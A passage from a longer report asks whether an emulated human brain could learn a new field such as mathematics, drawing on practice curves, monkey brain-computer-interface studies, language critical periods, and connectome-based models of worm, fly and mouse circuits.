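People get faster at a task as they repeat it, but each further repetition helps less. The traditional formula is the power law of practice,

$$T = aN^{-b},$$

where $T$ is the time the task takes on the $N$th attempt, $a$ is the time on the first attempt, and $b$ measures how quickly the person improves. Ten times the practice multiplies the time by $10^{-b}$. If $b = 0.3$, that is almost exactly one half.

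Suppose the historian has worked in archives for twenty years and needs an hour to transcribe a difficult page. With this value of $b$, her copy would need 180 more subjective years of practice to do it in thirty minutes, and another 1,800 to do it in fifteen. At 1,000 times human speed, the first 180 years take about 66 days. Doubling the hardware's speed would halve the outside time immediately. Practice is therefore a slow way to make software work faster, and it is worthwhile only if it also makes the transcriptions better, which the formula doesn't cover.

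The power law may also be the wrong curve for an individual. Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, explain that it appeared in early work because researchers averaged over participants, each of whom followed an exponential law more closely:

$$T = T_\infty + A e^{-cN}.$$

Here $T_\infty$ is the floor that practice cannot get below, $A$ is how far above the floor the person starts, and $c$ is the rate of learning. Quick learners soon stop improving while slow learners carry on, so the group average levels off slowly. If $c$ varies between people according to a gamma distribution, a curve with a long right side, with shape $k$ and scale $\theta$, the average of $e^{-cN}$ is exactly $(1+\theta N)^{-k}$. For large $N$ this approaches a power law, even though each person's own curve is exponential.

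The choice of curve hardly matters for an experiment that lasts a few weeks, but it matters a great deal for an emulation that could practice for centuries. Suppose practice halves the historian's distance from her floor every two years. After twenty years, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains, and her copy could work for another 180 years without any improvement that a reader would notice.

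Both curves assume that improvement slows steadily from the start, but Evans and colleagues note clear exceptions. For most of the tasks they examined, the results in *Refining the Law of Practice* favour a delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly at first and make the ordinary exponential gains later. That is mildly encouraging for somebody who has made no progress yet. But these curves describe how fast people do things they can already do, and speed isn't the historian's problem with algebra.

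### Practice, aptitude and far transfer

Macnamara and colleagues pooled studies of deliberate practice, meaning practice designed to improve performance. People who practised more tended to perform better, but practice left most of the difference between people unexplained, and it explained less in education and the professions than in games and music. The analysis compares different people, so it can't show how far a single person would get with a thousand years of practice. Some of the association may also arise because people who are good at something often practise it more.

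A study of Swedish twins by Mosing and colleagues comes closer to the case of the copies. Identical twins share their genes and usually a childhood home, so they are the existing people most like two copies of one person. When one identical twin had practised music more than the other, that twin was no better at telling pitches, melodies and rhythms apart. The test measured only hearing, and the twin who practised more could presumably play more pieces. The result is therefore consistent with practice adding skill without improving at least this aptitude. Twins are still only a rough substitute for copies, which would share every memory up to the day of the scan.

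If centuries of careful argument about the past made the historian better at proofs, that would be far transfer, and it would count as expansion if it got her through the course. Sala and Gobet reviewed experiments on whether training in chess, music or memory tasks improves performance in distant subjects. In the better-controlled ones, where the comparison group also did something new and engaging, the benefit shrank to little or nothing. No such experiment has run for anything like a century. Still, an unaltered copy has the historian's own slow rules, and there is no particular reason to think that running them on a computer would make them start to produce far transfer.

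### Very long lives

A copy might keep studying mathematics until it understood. At 1,000 times human speed, 200 subjective years take 73 days, so people outside the machine would not have to wait long. Hanson thinks the mind itself might be the obstacle. He argues that brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, and that within a few subjective centuries (three would take less than four months at the same speed) an em would no longer be able to compete with younger ones and would have to retire.

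Hanson sees this as an example of a general tendency. In his blog post *Why Does Software Rot?*, he proposes that systems that adapt to one context, including brains, species, product designs and programs, become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objects that some of the most heavily patched software is also the most flexible. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of Linux for one type of personal computer, and after decades of changes it runs much of the internet and many phones. Hanson replies that people can change a system's content without disturbing the rest, but can't do the same with its architecture. He says Linux grew because its architecture suited a stable problem, and that people mostly have to start again when a new problem needs a different architecture.

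In the historian's case, the reply leaves open the important question of whether algebra is content in Hanson's sense. More history is, and perhaps Portuguese is too. If algebra is, her copy might learn it even after three hundred years. But if learning it would require changing something that all her other knowledge depends on, each further century of studying history would make it harder.

One reader of Hanson's blog, in *Can you think of exceptions?*, doubts that brains rot from experience. The reader argues that brains improve for decades as people give them new tasks, and decline because their cells age, as muscle and liver cells do. If that is right, an emulation built without ageing could go on learning for a very long time. Another comment, under Hanson's post, attributes older scientists' resistance to new theories to declining memory, energy and sleep, but also to incentives, since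 what an established scientist knows is worth most under the old theory. An emulation could escape the decline and still have the incentives, so the historian's copy might not want to be a beginner at anything after two centuries as the leading authority on a subject.

The figures on ageing and expertise do not settle which side is right. Hanson, as *Book Review* quotes him, draws on work by Galenson that divides artists into experimental ones, who find their way by trial and error, and conceptual ones, who start from an idea. Their best work tends to come at these ages:

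| | Experimental | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 46–52 | 24–34 |
| Novelists | 38–50 | 29–40 |
| Film directors | 45–63 | 27–43 |

If bodily ageing alone determined when painters peak, both kinds should peak at about the same age. The conceptual painters' early peak is compatible with Hanson's view, because people of thirty-four have not aged much. They may have become set in their ways or used up their best ideas. The experimental painters seem to need decades of experience. Everyone in the table gained experience while their body aged, so we can't tell from these ages what two hundred years of experience would do without bodily ageing.

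Copies would make the experiment easy to run, because an operator could run one copy of the historian ahead for three centuries, with a mathematics course every decade, and let the others see the result before they committed themselves. If that copy grew rigid, the operator could go back to the file from the day of the scan, but would lose everything the copy had learned since. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the height of their careers, and later ones to be of young people, who learn better. The historian was scanned at forty, after failing the course, so going back to the file would not restore a younger brain.

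## What keeps an adult brain from learning a new field

The historian's exam marks would look much the same whatever made her fail. She might lack knowledge or skills that the course builds on, or be unable to hold enough of a proof in mind. Her neurons might not readily produce the patterns of activity that the subject requires. A critical period might have ended before she met a decent teacher, or she might not care enough about mathematics to keep at it. These causes overlap, but each needs a different remedy, and giving her copy more time would address only some of them.

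### Missing prerequisites

Mathematics is hard on people with gaps. To integrate $1/(x^2-1)$ by the usual method, a student first splits it up:

$$\frac{1}{x^2-1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{x-1} - \frac{1}{x+1}\right).$$

Someone who was never sure how to add a half and a third will get stuck when a calculus problem requires it, and may conclude that she can't do calculus. Small gaps also add up. If a course has twenty steps, each building on the last, a student with a 99 per cent chance of following each step has an 82 per cent chance of following them all. At 95 per cent per step, the chance falls to 36 per cent. So two people with nearly the same aptitude could get very different results.

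Iuculano and colleagues (2015) tested how much teaching can help when a learning difficulty appears to come from a fault in the brain. They gave eight weeks of one-to-one tutoring in simple arithmetic to primary-school children with and without a mathematical learning disability. Before the tutoring, the children with the disability did worse, and scans taken while they worked showed more activity in several brain regions than the other children had. Afterwards they had caught up, and the researchers could no longer use the scans to tell the groups apart.

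The groups were small, so the scans could have missed a remaining difference. The children were about eight years old and doing sums. Catching up on sums doesn't mean they would learn the next topic as fast as their classmates, so the study is better evidence about skill than about aptitude. It is still a good reason not to assume that unusual brain activity during mathematics is a permanent defect. If the historian's copy had a similar problem, patient tutoring that starts with fractions might correct it.

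### Holding a proof in mind

People use working memory to hold information in mind for several seconds while they work with it. Most people can hold only a handful of unrelated items, so a proof that requires the reader to remember three definitions, an assumption and the goal may leave no room for the next line.

What counts as one item depends on what the person knows. A beginner sees $(a+b)^2$ as a string of symbols, while someone fluent in algebra sees one familiar object. In a 1980 experiment, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon had a student practise recalling strings of digits for more than 230 hours. His span rose from 7 digits to 79, largely because he learned to treat groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could recall only about six.

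With long study, the historian's copy could therefore fit more mathematics into the same limited working memory. She could also write things down, as mathematicians do. But a new subject is hardest at the beginning, when nothing is familiar yet, and she may never get far enough to start seeing the symbols in groups. Enlarging her working memory would mean altering the circuits that sustain its activity, or connecting something to them.

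### Patterns that neurons don't readily produce

The best evidence on what a circuit can learn comes from monkeys that moved a computer cursor with their brain activity. A brain-computer interface records neurons and uses a formula chosen by the experimenters to turn their activity into cursor movements. The experimenters can change the formula, work out exactly which activity would now move the cursor correctly, and see whether the monkey can produce it.

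Suppose the interface reads only two neurons, A and B, whose firing rates rise and fall together because they share an input. If we plot A's firing rate against B's, the points fall along a line through (10, 10), (20, 20) and (30, 30) spikes per second. This line is the pair's intrinsic manifold, the set of activity patterns that the existing network tends to produce. Each neuron can fire at 10 or 30 spikes per second, but A doesn't fire at 30 while B fires at 10, so the point (30, 10) is off the line.

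Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the two rates, and let the cursor's speed to the right be

$$v = r_A + r_B - 40.$$

The pattern (30, 30) moves the cursor right at a speed of 20, and (10, 10) moves it left at the same speed. If the experimenters reverse the formula to $v = 40 - r_A - r_B$, the monkey has to break a habit, but it can still use its old patterns for the opposite directions. If they choose $v = r_A - r_B$, all the old patterns give a speed of zero because the two rates are equal. To move the cursor, the monkey must make the two neurons fire at different rates, although they have always risen and fallen together.

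Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, ran the full-sized version with two rhesus monkeys. They recorded 85 to 91 signals through electrodes in the primary motor cortex, an area that helps control movement, while the animals steered a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. Instead of a line, the usual patterns filled a space of about ten dimensions. Leaving out the smoothing that the interface applied, the cursor's velocity was

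$$v = K F r,$$

where $r$ lists the firing rates, $F$ converts them into the strengths of ten shared patterns, and $K$ converts those strengths into movement. A change to $K$ stays within the manifold, like the reversed formula. A change to $F$ goes outside it, like $v = r_A - r_B$.

Each day the monkeys began with a formula that suited them. After 250 or 400 trials, the researchers switched to a new one without warning and kept it for another 400 or 600. The animals regained good control in the 42 sessions with a change inside the manifold, but mostly stayed bad at the task in the 54 sessions with a change outside it. When the original formula came back, the monkeys were briefly clumsy only after changes inside the manifold, presumably because they had learned something in those sessions and had to switch back.

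Sadtler and colleagues also checked whether the difference in learning arose only because the outside changes were bigger. The difference remained after they matched the two kinds of change for how much each hurt performance at first, how far the new formula was from the old one, and how much each signal's preferred direction of movement would have to change.

Even when the monkeys succeeded, they seem to have mostly reused the patterns of neural activity their motor cortex already had, putting them to different uses. The historian's copy would be doing something similar if it got through a statistics course by treating every theorem as a kind of historical argument. That might work for much of the course, but it would fail wherever the subject needed a pattern the copy didn't already have.

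### New patterns after a week

Each session lasted only hours, and Sadtler and colleagues suspected that patterns outside the manifold might need several days of practice. Oby and colleagues, from the same research group, tested this in 2019 by training monkeys in steps on a formula that required such patterns. The monkeys learned it after about a week, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills*, and their neurons produced patterns that the researchers had not seen before. Because the researchers had written the formula, they could calculate how each pattern would move the cursor and show that the new patterns caused the improvement. University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* also stresses this link.

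The two neurons show why steps might help. An animal learning by trial and error needs to succeed occasionally, and with $v = r_A - r_B$ its usual patterns never move the cursor. Now mix the formulas, with four parts of the original to six parts of the new one:

$$v = 0.4\,(r_A + r_B - 40) + 0.6\,(r_A - r_B) = r_A - 0.2\,r_B - 16.$$

The old pattern (30, 30) still moves the cursor right, at a speed of 8. If B is a little lower, at (30, 20), the speed rises to 10. The animal can now get a reward for a small departure from the line, and once it has learned to make that departure, the experimenters can shift the mixture further. A good mathematics course works in much the same way when students can solve most of each problem with methods they already know.

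It is less certain why the second kind of learning takes so much longer. A modelling paper, *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, suggests that learning within the manifold needs only small changes to synapses, whereas activity that isn't confined to it needs larger and more variable changes. Another, *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation*, finds that the skills a network has already learned affect how quickly it adapts later. So a missing prerequisite and a missing pattern can be hard to tell apart. The historian's neurons might readily produce the right patterns if she had learned more algebra as a child.

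Learning mathematics may be much more forgiving than the task these monkeys faced. The interface required particular neurons to behave in particular ways, whereas a student can pass an exam with any pattern of activity that gets her to the right answer. The manifold may also depend partly on the experiment. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises the possibility that neural activity looks simple because researchers give animals simple tasks. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, likewise allow that such structure may come either from the circuit or from whatever the circuit represents. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that recombining familiar ideas might use patterns within the manifold, while creating new kinds of idea might need patterns outside it, but nobody has tested this for mathematics.

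A faithful emulation should have the same difficulty as the living animal. If an emulated monkey learned every outside formula in an hour, its builders should suspect they had got the slow rules wrong. The historian's copy would still have the advantage of speed, since a week's training would take about ten minutes at 1,000 times human speed.

### Sequences that run one way

A brain that can produce the activity patterns a new skill needs may still be unable to produce them in the required order. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby and colleagues (2025) challenged monkeys to change the natural order of activity in their motor cortex, including by running it backwards. University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) reports that even with live feedback on their own neural activity and extended practice, the monkeys could neither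 reverse the sequence nor veer off its usual path.

A small model shows why reversal might be so hard. Let $z$ be a point on a flat plane that stands for the network's activity, and let

$$z(t+1) = R\,z(t) + b(t),$$

where $R$ turns the point 30 degrees clockwise about the centre at each step and $b$ is input from elsewhere in the brain. With no input, the activity circles clockwise. To make it circle the other way at the same speed, the input has to move it, at every step, from 30 degrees clockwise of where it was to 30 degrees anticlockwise. These two points are 60 degrees apart on the circle, so the distance between them equals the circle's radius. The input therefore has to be as strong as the activity itself, and to arrive in exactly the right direction each time. Changing $R$ would be another way to do it, but that means changing the network.

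The 2019 and 2025 results are compatible, since an animal might gain a new pattern and still be unable to reverse an old sequence. The monkeys may also have needed more time. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary on the study, says only that the sequences "cannot change rapidly". Weeks of graded steps produced new patterns, but whether they could also change sequences is an open question. It matters for the historian if reasoning in algebra requires her brain to move between ideas in an order that it resists.

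Some evidence now comes from people. Busch and colleagues (2026) had volunteers steer an avatar through a virtual world using brain activity measured by MRI. The preprint *Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry* explains that they hoped to make such interfaces easier to learn by building them around each person's manifold. The University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026) reports that people adapted quickly when a new mapping stayed within the manifold and made little progress when it didn't. MRI tracks blood flow, so the volunteers' manifold describes patches of tissue containing huge numbers of neurons. That makes the agreement with the monkeys more interesting, but the agreement can't show whether the same mechanism is responsible. No one has yet reported giving the volunteers a week of stepwise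 training.

### The age limit on grammar

Adults who move to a new country often make mistakes in its language that their children don't. To find out when the ability to learn grammar declines, Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018) analysed results from an online English grammar quiz taken by about two thirds of a million people. They needed so many people to separate the effects of current age, starting age and years of practice. A thirty-year-old who has used English for ten years must have started at twenty, so if she does badly, the cause could be her age, her late start or her lack of practice.

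They separated these by fitting a curve for how fast people learn at each age. In simplified form, the share of the grammar that someone has mastered by age $a$, having started at age $a_0$, is

$$g(a) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{a_0}^{a} r(u)\,du\right),$$

where $r(u)$ is the learning rate at age $u$. In the best fit, the rate held steady through childhood and fell from about seventeen. People generally had to start by ten or twelve to end up like native speakers, well before the rate dropped, because full mastery takes many years and later starters ran out of fast ones.

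The drop at seventeen may not be biological. Many people leave school, start work and have less time for a language at about that age. The quiz also tested each person only once, so it didn't track how anyone's learning changed as they aged. Van der Slik and colleagues later reanalysed the data by type of learner and found that, for some, a steady decline fitted better than a sudden one. Older learners do worse on average in both analyses, but the two differ on whether there is a critical period for language learning that ends at a certain age.

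Suppose, for illustration, that $r$ in the equation is 0.1 per year in childhood and 0.01 at forty. Reaching 95 per cent takes about $3/r$ years, which is 30 years at the first rate and 300 at the second. A living forty-year-old would die long before then, and if her rate kept shrinking, she might never reach 95 per cent even if she lived for ever. An emulation of her that doesn't age might keep its rate of 0.01 indefinitely. Running at 1,000 times human speed, it would reach 95 per cent in about 110 days.

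This works only if bodily ageing causes the decline. If a first language gets in the way of a second, or if experience itself makes brains rigid, as Hanson argues, the copy's learning rate could keep falling. Some critical periods might also close completely, in which case the copy could learn nothing that depends on them unless they were reopened.

It isn't clear that mathematics has a critical period. Most people who learn university mathematics start at about eighteen, just after the ability to learn grammar supposedly drops. If there is a critical period, it may be for a more basic skill learned earlier in childhood, such as an easy feel for quantities. The historian would struggle to learn mathematics if she had missed that period, but we can't tell from the grammar quiz whether it exists.

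### Not wanting to learn it

For a living person, lack of interest is often a less serious obstacle than the others, because a new teacher or a good reason can change her mind. But interest also depends on how well the work is going. Sadtler and colleagues left out sessions in which an animal attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new formula. For one monkey, that removed 9 of 48 sessions with a formula outside the manifold but only 2 of 30 with a formula inside it. Perhaps the monkey gave up more often with the outside formulas because nothing it did was working.

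The experiments can't completely rule out that the monkeys could have produced new patterns if they had tried harder. But when the monkeys relearned the task, they reused their old patterns in the ways that gave the most accurate control, which bored animals probably wouldn't have made the effort to do.

The copy of the historian starts with her dislike of algebra and her memory of failing it. Running the copy a thousand times faster won't help it learn if it closes the textbook after ten minutes. It might come to care about mathematics through history, for example by needing probability to study early life insurance. Otherwise someone would have to change what it finds rewarding, and if that removed its impatience with abstraction, it might write duller books.

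### What two hundred years would do

Suppose the copy gets two hundred subjective years, a good tutor and as much paper as it wants. The tutor could start by finding out what is holding it back. A test on school algebra would reveal missing prerequisites, which the copy should be able to learn first, perhaps within a year or two. If the copy can follow every line of a proof on paper but loses track of the argument when the page is covered, working memory is at least part of the problem. More time would help with that too, because the symbols would become familiar, but the copy would still struggle with anything that combined too many new ideas at once.

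A lack of persistence would be easy to recognise, and no amount of time would fix it unless the copy found its own reason to continue. Two hundred years is much longer than anyone has ever studied a subject they disliked.

The hard case is a copy that knows its fractions, uses paper, works willingly and still makes no progress. Its neurons may not produce the patterns that the subject needs, or its learning may have slowed with age. If learning has only slowed, two hundred years might be enough. If the patterns are missing, training might still produce them, since the monkeys produced activity after a week of training that they had not produced after hours. But the experimenters knew which activity they wanted and could reward each step towards it. The tutor would see only wrong answers and could not tell which of them showed progress.

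## Reading what a circuit does from its wiring

The tutor can see only the copy's answers, but whoever runs the copy also has its file. The file contains every neuron, every connection and its strength, so whatever keeps the historian from learning mathematics is somewhere in it. Finding it by inspecting the file would make many lessons unnecessary.

Researchers can run a working emulation and see which neurons fire. It is harder to work out what a circuit is for, or what the whole brain knows and could learn. Biologists have been trying to answer all of these questions in small animals with less information, because they usually start from a map of a dead brain that leaves out much of what an emulation would have to contain.

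### Three hundred neurons in a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which are so alike from one worm to the next that each one has a name. Biologists have had a connectome of the worm since 1986, but the map took a long time to finish. The 1986 version was pieced together from five animals, according to a 2025 history of worm simulation in the magazine Asterisk, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) mentions a major gap in the wiring of the nerve cord.

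In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. According to Asterisk, the group had the wiring but didn't know the electrical properties of the connections, so they used machine learning to find values that made the model respond like a real worm. Their model shows that the wiring can produce the response, but not that anyone could have predicted the response from the wiring, because the group trained the model to respond that way.

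Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to a flash of light and glow when active. Then they triggered one neuron at a time and watched the others for 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, triggering the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

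They also used a computer model to predict the responses from the connectome. It took the strength of each connection from the wiring, guessed from gene activity whether the connection excites or inhibits, and followed signals along every route, direct or indirect. A standard score for such predictions is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is a measured response, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all the measured responses. Perfect predictions score 1. Somebody who ignores the wiring and guesses the average every time scores 0, and the model scored below 0.

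The wiring did carry some information. Pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger actual ones. But many directly connected pairs showed no response at all. When Randi and colleagues used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every known connection, the predictions improved but were still poor.

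Some of the missing signals bypass synapses, as in the oxytocin cells that Byrnes describes. The worm's neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift to any cell with a suitable receptor. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the wiring model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants that can't release neuropeptides properly. The mutants' signals also matched the wiring somewhat better overall. A map of neuropeptide signaling may help, and *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) offers a draft, based on which neurons make each peptide and which have a receptor for it.

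The failure may look worse than it is. The engineered worms were less active than normal ones, and the experimenters held them still. The model also relied on assumptions about how fast signals travel and how neurons combine them, which may account for some of the error. Randi and colleagues add that signaling by drifting peptides may suit a very small animal but might be slower or weaker over the distances in a mammal's brain. Still, building an emulation from synapses alone would be a large risk, since that approach does badly on the simplest nervous system with a complete map.

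Worm models have improved since 2004, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that those with realistic wiring and a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of the neurons that choose between crawling forwards and backwards. Its builders stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the results with the map from living worms. With no stimulation, the model settles into a state that favours crawling forwards, a bias that earlier research had also found in the worm's network. This result concerns what the circuit does, but the builders already knew that the circuit was involved in crawling.

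### Sugar on a fly's tongue

Wiring has been a much better guide in the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses as a network of simple spiking units, much like those described by the equation for $V_i$ near the start of this report. They took the wiring from the connectome, used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and took almost everything else from earlier studies. The one number they had left to choose was how much a single synapse changes the receiving neuron's voltage.

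When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, and the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 versions with shuffled connection strengths. They could then silence neurons one by one to find which ones the response needs.

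Researchers tested 164 of the model's predictions on living flies, and 91 per cent held. That figure slightly overstates the model's predictive ability. A large part of the testing was a screen of 106 types of neuron to see whether activating each type makes a fly extend its proboscis. Only 14 types did. The model got 101 of the 106 right, but answering "no" every time would have got 92 right. Excluding the screen, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

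The model's most convincing prediction was that activating a poorly understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong. This was unexpected because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. Shiu and colleagues confirmed the prediction in real flies, including the exception for strong sugar.

The fly model did well despite being cruder and covering a bigger brain, but it faced a very different test from the worm model. The worm model had to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, most with no strong pathway between them. The fly model mostly had to predict whether a neuron would respond or matter at all, in short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle. As one would expect, it failed on neurons that work by quietening others, because every neuron in the model is already silent until something excites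 it. It also missed the role of a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides.

Shiu and colleagues could ask what the feeding circuit does because other researchers had already found the neurons where it begins, which taste sugar, and the neuron where it ends, which lifts the proboscis. The historian's brain has neurons that respond to light from a page and neurons that move a pen, but a great deal happens between them, and no part of it is labeled as being for algebra.

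Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used connections in the fly's visual system to predict that six types of neuron help the fly see shapes and respond to the orientation of an edge. He worked out which part of the eye feeds each neuron, and the arrangement of those inputs suggested the neuron's function. This was easier because the fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, and because people already know a lot about how brains detect edges. Nobody has a comparable idea of what a circuit for proofs should look like. Experimenters had not yet tested Seung's predictions when he published them.

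### Training a model to fill the gaps

A connectome usually lacks the numbers that describe how each neuron and synapse behaves. If researchers know what a circuit is for, they can search for values that make a model of the circuit perform that function. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. By assuming that neurons of the same type behave alike, they reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. They then trained the model on video until it could estimate which way things were moving, without using any recordings of neural activity from a fly.

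They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with 26 earlier studies of living flies. Some neurons in this system respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting darker. The ten models' typical prediction was correct for all 32 types whose preference experimenters had established. The models also identified the two families of neurons that detect motion. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still got most of the brightness preferences right but did badly on motion, so the wiring mattered but wasn't enough without training on the task.

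The method depends on knowing that the real circuit performs the task the researchers use for training. Suppose they took the historian's wiring without the missing numbers and trained it to do algebra. If they succeeded, they would have found numbers that let wiring like hers do algebra, but they would have no evidence that her brain uses those numbers. In a finished emulation, the builders have already set the numbers, so this training would change the copy rather than describe it.

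### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick said it was impossible to get the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a project, MICrONS, that came close. The team recorded around 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same piece of its brain and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. People have checked only some of the reconstruction by hand.

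Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to test the old idea that neurons which respond to similar things connect to each other. Neurons that lie close together often respond alike whether or not they are connected, so they compared each neuron's partners with neurons whose branches came within 5 micrometres of its output fibre without forming a synapse. The partners' responses were more similar to the neuron's own, both within and between brain areas, across 148 neurons and their 4,811 partners.

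This link between structure and function in a mammal is real but statistical. Neurons that responded more alike had larger synapses between them, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in synapse size (0.032 squared). Looking at a single large synapse would therefore reveal almost nothing about what its two neurons have in common. Ding and colleagues also trained an artificial network to classify images and found that it developed a similar pattern of connections. Removing those connections hurt its performance more than removing random ones did, which suggests that the pattern is useful, at least in the artificial network.

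The best predictions of what the mouse's neurons would do came from a network trained on recorded activity, with no wiring data, which Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and real responses, adjusted for the randomness of real neurons so that a perfect model would score 1. For the mouse whose brain the project mapped, typical scores ran from 0.58 to 0.76. The network's description of what each neuron responds to also helped predict the neuron's anatomical type and its connections.

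This is encouraging for an emulation, because the operator could record every neuron for as long as she liked. But such a model predicts responses without explaining how the circuit produces them, and it is little help in predicting what the mouse could learn.

No wiring diagram of single neurons exists for a whole human brain. Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Whole-Brain Models*, describe two kinds of model that researchers mostly develop separately. One kind links brain regions according to scans and reproduces realistic patterns of activity, but it can't perform tasks. The other can perform tasks such as recognising objects or processing speech, but its architecture bears little resemblance to the brain's. They see "no principled bridge" between the two, though they list several early attempts at one.

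### Different brains with the same behaviour

Even complete knowledge of how a brain behaves would not reveal its structure, because many structures can produce the same behaviour. Take a signal $x$ that passes through two synapses in a row, with strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$. The output is

$$y = w_1 w_2 x.$$

If the strengths are 2 and 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. Anyone who knows the strengths will always work out the same answer. But somebody who sees only the output can't tell whether the strengths are 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or some other pair that multiplies to 6.

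These brains behave identically until something changes them. Suppose an engineer adds 1 to the first strength. Or suppose the brain learns by a rule that changes each strength in proportion to its effect on the output, adding $0.01\,w_2$ to $w_1$ and $0.01\,w_1$ to $w_2$:

| Brain | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output | Output after adding 1 to $w_1$ | Output after one step of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
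| A | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.13 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6.37 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6.37 |

The same tweak raises A's output by 3, B's by 6 and C's by only 1. B and C also learn almost three times as fast as A, although all three use the same rule and start with the same skill. Testing each of them once would show no difference in aptitude.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder found the same thing in a more realistic circuit, in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They modeled a small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters that produces a rhythm to move part of the stomach. They simulated about 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit, each with a different combination of neurons and synapse strengths. More than 400,000 produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had very different synapse strengths from others.

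The operator of an emulation can still predict what it will do, because she has all the synaptic strengths. She can run the copy and watch, or change a strength and run it again. It is harder to work backwards from an ability she wants to the strengths that would produce it. Having many solutions makes that search easier in one way, since she needs only one. In the stomach model, about one combination in fifty worked. Combinations that would let the historian do algebra but otherwise leave him unchanged are presumably much rarer among the possible settings of hundreds of trillions of synapses.

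Builders who adjust a copy's unknown parts until it behaves like the historian may therefore build brain B when she has brain A. A tweak's success on such a copy would be poor evidence that it would have worked on her.

### One map with several possible behaviours

The opposite problem is that an accurate but incomplete wiring diagram can support several behaviours. *In Silico* (2021) warns that models built on connectivity may be severely limited without data on ion channels (the pores that let current into a neuron), direct electrical junctions and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond.

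In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied how well wiring predicts a network's activity when the properties of its individual neurons are unknown. They built pairs of artificial networks with identical connection strengths but different neuron properties. One network, the teacher, stood for a real brain, and they trained the other, the student, to imitate it by adjusting only those properties. The shared wiring often did little to constrain the student's activity. When they also trained the student to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons, the rest of its neurons began to behave like the teacher's too.

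The fly's motion detectors show both the problem and this remedy. One type, T4c, responds to bright edges that move upwards. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their 50 models, all with the same connectome, fell into three groups. In one group T4c preferred upward motion, in another downward, and in the third it had no preference. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group's error was less than half a per cent below the next best. But keeping only the models that matched the real T4c also corrected the behaviour of two types of neuron that feed into it.

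Sparse wiring also makes it easier to infer what neurons do from their connections. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, training models that were given which neurons were connected but not how strongly. The typical correlation between the models' responses and those of the original neurons was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 per cent did. With rough estimates of the connection strengths, it stayed above 0.9 in both cases. Real brains are sparsely wired, and a scan detailed enough for an emulation should give at least rough strengths.

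These problems mainly affect the people who build the emulation, who would need recordings from living tissue as well as a scan. Once a faithful copy is running, its operator can record any of its activity.

### A chip with nothing hidden

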